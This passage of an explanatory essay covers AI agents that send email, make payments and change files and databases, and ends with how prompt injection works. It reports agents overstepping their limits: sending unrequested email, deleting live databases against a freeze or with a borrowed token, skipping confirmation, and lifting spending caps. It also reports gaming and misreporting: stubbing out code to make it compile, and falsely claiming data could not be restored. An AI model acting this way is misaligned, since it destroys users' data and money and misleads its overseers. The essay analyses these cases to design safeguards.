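Scheduled actions are harder to approve because the user may be absent when they run. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that users who are offline during a scheduled run may not be able to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. To undo an action, it advises following the link in Spark's confirmation and making the change in the relevant Google service. That works for a label or a calendar entry, but once an email has been sent, the link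 can lead only to the user's own copy. Microsoft lets users who activate a scheduled prompt run it immediately so they can watch and approve the first run, but later runs may involve emails that had not yet arrived.

### What an administrator can switch off

In ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, although a new workspace starts with a selected set already on. Administrators can allow an app's read actions and block its write actions, where the app supports this. They can also decide what happens when OpenAI adds an action later. Disabling new actions doesn't turn off those already enabled, so the assistant may still be able to send email.

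The mail provider's permissions are a firmer control. ChatGPT can send Outlook mail only if the organisation's Microsoft administrator has granted permission to send, and Google Workspace administrators have similar control over Gmail. Without that permission, neither a ChatGPT setting nor a persuasive email can make the assistant send anything through that connection. However, administrators can't use this permission to allow replies to colleagues while blocking messages to journalists.

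itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a notice to customers, describes a Microsoft change that began in May 2026 and let people draft and send Outlook email directly in Copilot Chat. The feature was on by default for licensed users and required no action from administrators, so a company could have an assistant able to send email without having considered whether it should.

### Agents with addresses of their own

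An agent can have its own email address. OpenAI's dots are always-on assistants, and users define what a dot can do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that by 2 December 2026 dots were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans and on by default in Enterprise. Six days later, OpenAI began giving them email addresses. Sharma (2026), in *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses*, describes how a user can forward a contract to a dot and ask for the changes, or copy the dot into a thread and have it find a time to meet.

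This arrangement considerably reduces two of the dangers of a mailbox. Through its own address, the dot receives only the messages and attachments that someone shares with it, not the rest of the owner's archive, and its replies come from an address recognisably different from the owner's. Only the owner can assign it tasks by email. It can reply to the original sender and to anyone in the To or CC fields, but it can start a new email only to its owner.

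Strangers can still reach a dot indirectly, since a forwarded email contains whatever its author wrote. A dot may also reply without approval if automated checks confirm that the response and the recipients match the original email. I expect such a check to catch a reply addressed to an outsider. I am less sure it would catch a remark meant for one person going to everyone on the thread, because they all received the original. The owner can ask for a draft instead, but has to remember to ask.

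Companies have let chatbots send email in a more limited way. Voiceflow, a service for building customer-service agents, suggests connecting one to Gmail to send confirmations, receipts and summaries of support requests. Each email needs a recipient, a subject and a body, and the agent's builder either sets each of these in advance or lets the agent fill it in. This choice matters most for the recipient, as it did for the account number in the payment tool. If the agent collects the address in conversation, one wrong letter can send a customer's details to a stranger in the company's name.

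People who run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computers also act as its administrators. They choose its mail tools, credentials and approval rules, and may have nobody to check those choices. One alternative is for the user to set limits that the mail app enforces. Spark, a mail app unrelated to Google's agent of the same name, has added a separate "Send" permission for agents that use it from the command line.

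Spark justifies the feature by saying that drafts pile up, and that a person who has to click through them one at a time has gained little. It adds that many replies need no second look because the user made the decision when writing the prompt. That's convincing for "tell Ana I'm running ten minutes late", but "answer this morning's email" leaves the agent to decide most things, including what to promise and to whom.

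### Mail that nobody meant to send

Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission?* reports that a user asked Gemini to draft an email to send, then asked for the text in a form they could copy and paste. Gemini sent the email instead. If the user missed Gmail's undo period, they could only write again to explain. Workalizer, a software vendor retelling the user's complaint, thinks Gemini had prepared a draft linked to the Gmail account and took the second request as confirmation to send it. Nobody outside Google can verify that from the conversation, and how often this happens can't be estimated from a single second-hand report.

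The explanation is plausible, though, and it shows a weakness in any assistant that accepts approval in ordinary conversation. "Fine, give it to me" is ambiguous because it might mean "send it" or "show it to me". A Send button that only the user can press would remove this ambiguity, if the harness checks that the user pressed it before making the call.

TechRadar's test of ChatGPT in June 2026 had a milder failure. The tester asked it to send an email, then read and approved the message, which reached their work inbox within seconds. ChatGPT could not send an attachment, but it reported the problem, so a second email could easily fix it. If it had sent a message that promised a contract and included none, the recipient might have been the first to notice.

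In the same test, Gemini replied that it couldn't send messages or access the tester's accounts. But Google advertises that its Tasks feature in Gemini can send emails, and Workalizer describes a case in which Gemini sent one without being asked. Several products with different tools share the Gemini name, so checking which connections are switched on is more reliable than asking the assistant what it can do.

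Accidental deletion is harder to notice than accidental sending, because no recipient writes back. Google suggests using Spark to declutter an inbox by archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from lists. Archiving is safer than deleting because a message archived by mistake can still be found. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the bin for 30 days, which is enough time to recover one if the owner knows it is missing. But people delegate this chore because they haven't read the messages, so they won't look for one they never knew had arrived. An agent could instead move the messages it would delete into a folder for the owner to empty, which would save nearly as much work.

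## Moving money

A bank or a shop can sometimes return a mistaken payment, depending mostly on how the agent paid. An agent may use a card saved in a browser, a card number issued for the purchase, a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Four ways for an agent to pay

| Route | Who authorises the payment | What limits it | Whether anyone can reverse it | Who usually bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
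| Card saved in a browser | Whoever controls the logged-in browser, unless the shop or bank adds a check | The card's own limit | Often, through a refund or a card dispute | The shop or the bank if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the cardholder |
| Card credential issued for the agent | The user, for each purchase or through limits set in advance | The approved total, or those limits | As for any card | As for any card, but with better evidence of what the user approved |
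| Bank transfer | The account holder, or software holding a credential for the account | The bank's limits and the credential's | Seldom without the recipient's cooperation | Usually the account holder, unless the bank or the law provides a refund |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever holds the wallet's secret key | The balance, or a lower limit that the wallet enforces | No, although the recipient can choose to send the money back | The wallet's owner |

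An agent can shop with a saved card by opening a website where the user is already logged in, filling the basket and pressing the button that charges the card. To the shop, this looks like a purchase by a returning customer. Suppose the user asked for headphones under $150 and the card has $5,000 of credit left. The bank enforces only the $5,000 limit, because the $150 limit exists only as text in the agent's context.

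A credential issued for the agent can be much more limited than the user's card number. The card network supplies a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card behind it. If the token is valid for only one order, a thief who copies it gets far less than one who copies the card number. But a valid token doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong headphones and paying for them.

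The invoice agent from the earlier sections pays by bank transfer. The company can approve each transfer in its bank's app, or give the harness a credential that lets it make transfers without further approval. If the agent sends Harrow Lighting's €1,840 to the wrong account, the company can ask its bank to recall the money, but the recipient may already have spent it. Refund rules vary between countries and often depend on whether the customer authorised the transfer. This is hard to decide when an agent made the transfer, because the company authorised the agent to pay but did not want this particular payment.

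A cryptocurrency wallet suits software because a program that holds the key can pay at any hour without a bank's approval. This also means that no bank can help after a mistake. The simplest protection is to keep only a small amount in the wallet, such as $200, because the agent can't lose more than that.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

In late 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT find a product and buy it from a limited set of merchants. According to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), the process was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026. By then the company had redesigned how ChatGPT finds and compares products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

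On 10 June 2026, Visa said it had connected its payment network to ChatGPT. Users would link their Visa cards, and an agent could potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Visa promised spending limits, mandatory approval steps and approved merchants. Its chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, gave an example in which a customer asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and it finds and buys a pair. Neither Visa nor OpenAI disclosed what merchants or customers would pay for the service.

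PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026) described a partnership to make it easier for developers and merchants to accept payments that agents start. The payments were still in the future, according to Hale's headline the next day, *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (2026).

OpenAI launched the product on 13 November as ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through OpenAI's dots, and at launch it was open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. They must also be at least 18 and hold an eligible card issued in the US (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

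To make purchases with the wallet, the user adds a card once and asks a dot to find something, such as clothes or a hotel room. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a token for the transaction, and the dot completes the checkout. Neither the dot nor the merchant sees the real card number.

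OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. This is more cautious than Forestell's example, in which the customer set a budget and the chatbot did the rest. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For now, a person sees each total before the money moves. People will probably read purchase requests more carefully than Claude Code's users read theirs, because they will get fewer of them.

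金融界's *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also stopped taking a cut of purchases, at least for now. Many merchants have spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkout, and their fraud systems may decline a dot's purchase even when the token is valid. OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with fraud-prevention firms and payment providers on the remaining problems. Steele notes that some retailers have banned agents from their platforms.

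### Signing for headphones under $150

A user who is present can approve a payment with a fingerprint. Someone who wants an agent to buy headphones when the price drops may be away at that moment, so they have to give permission in advance, in a form that the shop and the card network can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allows.

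Google announced the protocol in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The version announced then had three mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two mandates. The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent buys. The payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, covers the amount, the payee and the card. Each mandate is open while it only sets limits, and closed once it refers to a particular order.

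Suppose Maya wants one of two models of wireless headphones for less than $150. Her agent drafts open mandates with these limits.

| Limit | In Maya's mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Either of two models, by product number | The merchant |
| Quantity | One | The merchant |
| Shops | Two named shops | The merchant and the payment companies |
| Amount | At most $149.99 | The payment companies |
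| Card | Her card ending 4242 | The payment companies |
| Expiry | Sunday at midnight | Everyone who receives a mandate |

The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent that obtained a copy couldn't use them. Maya reviews the limits on what the protocol's specification calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The model therefore can't show her one limit and have her sign another. She approves with a fingerprint, the software signs the mandates, and she can then put her phone away.

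On Friday night, one of the shops cuts the price of one model to $139, including tax and delivery. The purchase then goes through these steps.

1. The shop creates a signed checkout that lists the headphones and the total.
2. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document.
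3. The company that supplies Maya's card credential, such as her digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the payment with her limits. The card network does the same if it is involved. If everything matches, the agent receives a token.
4. The shop checks that the hash matches its latest version of the checkout, and that the item, the quantity and the shop itself are within Maya's limits.
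5. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout, then takes the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent and the companies involved.

If the agent tried to pay $189, the wallet company would have to refuse at step 3. If it added a $9 carrying case, the payment would still be under $150, but the shop would have to refuse at step 4 because Maya allowed only one item. A $139 pair with $12 delivery would fail too, since the limit applies to the whole payment. These checks must run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere in its system. A checker that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat that limit as violated, and can ask for Maya's direct approval instead.

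Using two mandates can also keep a shop from learning how much more Maya would have paid. The $149.99 limit is in the payment mandate, which the shop need not see if another company processes its payments. A shop that processes its own payments might see the limit.

Payment amounts are easy to get wrong. The protocol expresses them in whole cents, so $150.00 is 15000. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also defines the amount limit in whole cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed the example could write software that interprets a limit of 15000 as $15,000, and the signature would still be valid.

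### What Maya's signature does not prove

The signature shows that somebody approved a set of limits and that nobody has changed them since, but not that Maya read them. She may have asked for "good headphones for running" and approved two product numbers that meant nothing to her. The mandate lists product numbers because a shop's software can check those, but not whether headphones are good for running. The agent translates her request into product numbers before the mandate is signed.

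It also doesn't show that the agent chose well. The protocol's security section assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. An injected instruction might still lead the agent to the worse of the two product models or the more expensive shop, but Maya's limits cap the order at $149.99. Setting such limits is a sensible way to design a payment system, and they don't depend on the language model resisting injected instructions.

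In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent asks for Maya's consent on its own screen, then signs the mandate with the company's key instead of hers. A shop that accepts this mandate is trusting the company's account of what Maya agreed to. The protocol therefore requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing its signing key.

Another weak point is that the agent could use the same mandate more than once. Two $139 orders would each be within the limit, but together they would cost $278. The protocol requires the agent not to sign a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. It makes the language model, which is non-deterministic, responsible for following this rule, although it suggests that ordinary code could check each mandate before signing. Wallet companies, networks and processors may refuse overlapping orders, but they don't have to. Maya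 would be safer if they did, because her protection would no longer depend on the agent's side alone.

For recurring purchases, a user can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. An agent might have permission to buy coffee once a month for a year, at up to $40 a time and $400 in all. Without the total budget, it could spend up to $480. Somebody has to keep a running total to enforce the budget, since no single payment shows how much the agent has already spent.

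A spending cap is a much better safeguard when a bank or card network enforces it and the agent cannot change it than when it is kept in settings the agent can reach. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models lifted spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

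The documentation for AP2 lists the parties who might be accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer, the payment processor and the software layer that coordinates them. The protocol doesn't determine which of them is accountable. It provides evidence that a card network can use in a dispute, but others have to set the rules for settling it.

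Whether that evidence helps depends on what went wrong. If Maya's headphones arrive broken, it hardly matters that an agent ordered them. She can return them, and if the shop refuses, she can dispute the charge. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet users keep their card's protections in disputes such as one over a defective item. The shop remains responsible for returns and customer service.

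If the agent somehow paid $189, the mandate would show that Maya had allowed at most $149.99 and that a company had accepted the payment without checking properly. That would give her a strong case for a refund, and the companies could settle among themselves who should fund it.

The hardest case is an order that is within Maya's limits but isn't what she wanted. Suppose she asked for wireless headphones, but the agent put the wrong product number in the mandate and bought a pair with a cable. The shop sold exactly what the mandate allowed, and the signature supports its case. Maya may be able to return the headphones. If she can't, she will probably bear the loss unless the agent's provider has promised to cover such mistakes.

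ChatGPT Wallet's approval record could have a similar effect. It protects users against charges they never approved, but it also makes it harder for them to deny approving a charge they now regret. Banks have reason to want such records. ABC News reports that they are concerned about fraud claims when an agent uses a customer's card, including claims that the customer never authorised the purchase. If the card is saved in a browser, the bank may struggle to tell whether the user or the agent made the purchase, because the login, device and card can all be genuine in either case.

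If a bank transfer or cryptocurrency payment has already gone to the wrong person, a mandate could prove that it broke the user's limits, but someone would still have to get the money back or agree to replace it. Checks before payment therefore matter more for these payments than evidence afterwards. The first version of AP2 was designed mainly around cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. Its developers have also published a sample purchase that uses x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments.

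### Payment servers and actual payments

Stein found that the number of public MCP servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. Stein also found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because such payments have less oversight and there are fewer ways to reverse them.

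The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, seemingly in line with public agent tools of every kind, which grew about 36-fold over roughly the same period, from 4,888 to more than 177,000. By February, payment servers made up about 8% of the servers in Stein's collection. Their count is approximate because a language model decided which servers could make payments, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 83% of the time.

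As with other agent tools, a payment server may have been published without ever making a real payment. The sample agents published with AP2 use mock payment services, so people can watch a whole purchase without spending money.

Company announcements can also give a misleading impression of scale. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and Inquisitr puts its paying users at nearly 100 million. But ChatGPT Wallet opened to only some of the subscribers in one country, and neither figure measures how many people have bought anything with it. Similarly, the 60 firms that supported Google's protocol at its launch had endorsed a standard, but were not necessarily processing payments with it.

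Figures for money that agents have actually moved are much scarcer. The most useful would be the number and value of completed payments, and how many were refunded or disputed. Stein suggests that regulators track agents' share of all transactions, and whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times.

Card networks can count some agent purchases because they issue the tokens. AP2 also lets a merchant attach a signal to a transaction telling the card issuer that an agent was involved. But an agent that pays with a card saved in a browser may leave no such signal, so its purchases would be counted as the user's.

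## Changing files, code and databases

Agents change files far more often than they send email or pay for anything, because much of their work is programming. Most of these changes are easy to undo. In spring 2026, one engineer used agents to translate a half-million-line program in eleven days. That spring, an agent with similar tools took nine seconds to delete the booking records of car rental firms.

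### From reading a file to testing the change

Suppose the company with the invoice agent also has a small program that calculates sales tax, and it rounds some totals up by a cent. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the project for the rounding code, reads the file and writes a tool call with a proposed edit, which the harness applies. The agent then runs the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected answers. If a test fails, the error message is the next observation. Perhaps the test failed because a monthly report relied on the old rounding. The agent then reads and edits the report's file too, and runs the tests again.

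Unlike an agent sending email, an agent changing code can run a test and learn within seconds whether the change worked. The result doesn't depend on the agent's own reasoning, and nobody outside the company has seen the mistake if there is one.

An agent can edit a file with a dedicated tool or a shell command. An edit tool typically takes the file's name, the passage to replace and the new text, so the harness can refuse a call that names a file outside the project. The harness can also save a copy of the file before the edit. Anthropic offers this for Claude's editing tools and calls it checkpointing. Each user request that starts a turn becomes a restore point, and rewinding to it restores the files the agent edited and deletes those it created.

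A single shell command can replace a word in a thousand files, and a coding agent usually needs the shell to run tests. But a shell command can change or delete anything that the account running it can, including files unrelated to the project. Anthropic warns that checkpointing does not track files changed by shell commands, so a developer who rewinds after a bad run may recover files the agent changed with its editing tools but not files it deleted through the shell.

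A small mistake in a shell command can delete far more than intended. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of a case in which Claude Code was deleting three project folders and accidentally included a fourth path, which stood for the user's entire home directory. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a similar case from the month before. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~", a character that the shell also uses as shorthand for the home directory. When the agent tried to remove the folder, the shell interpreted the name as the home directory and deleted that instead. In both cases the account had permission to delete those files, so nothing stopped the command.

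OpenAI's agent has had similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB of downloads, source code and other files outside the project folder.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate the whole program from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

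The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took from 3 to 14 May, with Sumner supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to want the project to succeed. He also used a model that the company had not yet released, which was better than what most programmers had at the time.

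Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one Claude translated, two reviewed the result and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At its fastest, this process produced about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. The compiler later reported some 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the 64 Claudes as jobs.

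The finished change added just over a million lines, far too many for one person to read in eleven days. Sumner could still check it because Bun already had a thorough test suite. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

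That last check mattered because Claude had earlier replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders when Sumner told it to get the code to compile. An agent that does this might also skip a difficult test. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that the final version skipped or deleted no tests.

The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, cases where something that used to work no longer did, and says he and his colleagues have fixed them all. One came from a debugging check that looked almost identical in both languages. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, but this one also ran code that the feature needed, so the feature worked for developers and broke for some users.

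Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, compared with those 19 regressions. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching his installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

The port is strong evidence of what agents can do when a large, independent set of tests already exists. Few programs have tests this good, and personal files such as family photographs have none.

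### Why code is easier to get back

Programmers usually keep code under version control, most often with Git, which records the state of a project each time someone commits a change. A developer can return to any earlier commit, so if an agent ruins a file, the developer loses only the work since the last one. Colleagues and a hosting service generally hold further copies.

Uncommitted work is much less safe. About two minutes into the main run of the Bun port, one Claude ran a Git command that set aside uncommitted changes in a folder it shared with others. Another Claude restored them, but a later command discarded uncommitted work altogether. Sumner rewrote the instructions to forbid such commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the project.

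An agent may also be able to delete the version history. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified report that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history. The developer had told it to touch only a copy, but a link between folders apparently made the originals look like part of the copy. Agents can also delete copies on a server. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes the deletion of branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server after an agent misinterpreted an instruction. According to Matins (2026), Claude Code's auto mode has, since June 2026, blocked several Git commands that discard work unless the user asked for them.

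Personal files usually lack even this much protection. In November 2026, William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, warned others that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He had asked it to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports. Baude recovered everything because he kept the files in Dropbox, which stores earlier versions. Cross points out that nobody has published which model he used or how it reached his files, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a software fault or overly broad permissions.

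A live database is harder to restore than a folder because people keep changing it. A backup from 2 a.m. contains none of the day's orders, and customers can't use the service while the database is being restored. A single command can also delete many of the servers, networks and storage that a company rents in the cloud, together with the backups attached to them. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10 for the harm agents do, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

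### How agents deleted three live databases

An early case that became widely known in July 2025 involved Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. Fortune (2025) recounts it from the posts of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, who was trying out the service. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data.

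The model wrongly acted during the freeze. But the agent still had permission to write to the live database, so the freeze worked only as long as the model followed it. Replit later began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which addresses the permission problem even if models still act when told not to.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, recorded each step of an accident he was responsible for. In February 2026, he was moving a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Claude Code to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps an inventory of them in a "state file". Claude advised him to manage the new site separately from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

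Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that inventory, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and started creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. Claude then proposed finishing the clean-up with Terraform's command for destroying everything in the inventory. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

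The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work, as well as the automatic backups. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for AWS because he upgraded his support plan that night.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, but Claude also made an error. With the state file missing, the same command could have destroyed only the duplicates. It became dangerous when the correct state file was restored and Claude did not check its contents. Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He had let the agent run destructive commands on live resources without reading the plan first, and had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups.

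In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume and the database on it.

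The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the reservations made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

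The model made at least two errors. It deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, and it used a credential nobody had given it for the job. PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands, but those rules were text in the model's context and could not block a command. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation fits what it did, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can write such an explanation from the record of its actions.

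Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete live data. He describes every such token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the choice was not obvious to someone creating one. Both companies had reputations to protect. Even by Railway's account, the easiest way to get a token gave it far more power than the job required.

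Railway also let anyone who deleted a volume in its dashboard undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through a program's request on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended the 48-hour period to deletions by software.

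### What each safeguard prevents

All three agents could reach live data that their tasks did not require them to change. Several ordinary safeguards can prevent this or limit the damage, but each misses different cases.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Changes to files and systems outside it | Damage inside it, or through any connection it allows |
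| Separate test and live credentials | A mistake during testing that reaches live data | Mistakes during live work, or use of a live credential left within reach |
| Separate backups | Permanent loss of everything up to the last backup | Loss of newer data, and hours without service |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if somebody notices in time | An interruption, or damage from bad edits rather than deletions |

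If an agent's sandbox contains only a project's folder, a mistyped path can't reach the rest of the user's files. But a sandbox protects only what somebody has configured it to protect. For Bun's most demanding tests, Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's engineers, adds that each new capability needs more configuration, and that giving an agent access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The PocketOS agent could have deleted the volume from inside a sandbox if the sandbox had contained the token and allowed requests to Railway.

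Separate credentials would have protected PocketOS better, but only if the agent could reach just the test ones. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that had to add a single field but deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. The software required confirmation, but its error message included the option to skip it, and the agent used that option. A credential without permission to delete tables would have prevented the deletion even after the agent skipped confirmation.

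Companies also have a reason to choose whether they emphasise the agent's error or the human one. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a 13-hour outage at AWS after one of Amazon's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon called it human error and blamed an employee's overly broad access. That may well be correct, but it doesn't explain why the tool deleted the environment.

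Backups are useful after an agent deletes data if they work and the agent could not delete them too. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, so he would learn of a broken backup the next day instead of during an emergency. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that someone with command-line access can switch it off. An agent with the same access presumably could too.

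Delayed deletion works better for databases than for rarely opened files, because a company will usually notice within minutes that its service has stopped. Docker describes a man who let Claude Cowork organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to remove temporary Office files. Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. If nobody had opened that folder for a month, a 48-hour recovery period would not have helped.

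Automatic checks on each command can fill some of these gaps. According to Matins, auto mode now also blocks the Terraform command that destroyed Grigorev's platform, unless the user requested it. His case shows how hard that condition is to apply, because he had asked Claude to delete something, and the same command would have been fine with a different state file. Engadget reports that, according to Anthropic, the check can fail when, for example, the user's intent is ambiguous or Claude knows too little about the environment.

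Some engineers therefore supervise agents more closely on live systems. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses automatic approval for most work but checks every tool call himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Grigorev no longer lets his agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

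## Injected instructions and why stronger tools make them costlier

The deletions described in the previous section were unintended, but prompt injection involves an attacker who means to cause harm, such as by diverting a payment or stealing a file. The attack can work if an agent reads the attacker's text, follows it and has a suitable tool. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or access to the model.

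### One sequence of text

An agent chooses its next action from π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ is its whole context. That context includes both the user's request and the supplier's invoice, and nothing in the formula gives either more authority.

The way software prepares the context doesn't enforce a difference either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software joins the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins and what kind of text it is, but the model processes everything through the same mechanism. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions between the markers for a tool result, but this learned habit can fail on text unlike anything in the training data.

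Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a run as an alternating series of prompts p and responses r. The model samples each response from a distribution that depends on everything before it:

rᵢ₊₁ ~ P( · | p₁ + r₁ + … + pᵢ + rᵢ + pᵢ₊₁)

Here "+" means joining pieces of text end to end. The user's request is p₁, and later prompts carry the results of tool calls. If a supplier's text arrives in p₃, it can affect r₃ and every later response. Garby and colleagues define a prompt injection attack as one in which an earlier prompt "unduly" influences a response. The definition needs the word "unduly" because the invoice is supposed to influence the agent, which has to get the amount and the account number from it.

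Instructions in untrusted content can be legitimate. An invoice may contain a request for payment within 30 days, and a user who says "answer this morning's email" wants the agent to handle the senders' requests. The model therefore has to judge from the text's meaning which requests fall within the user's task.

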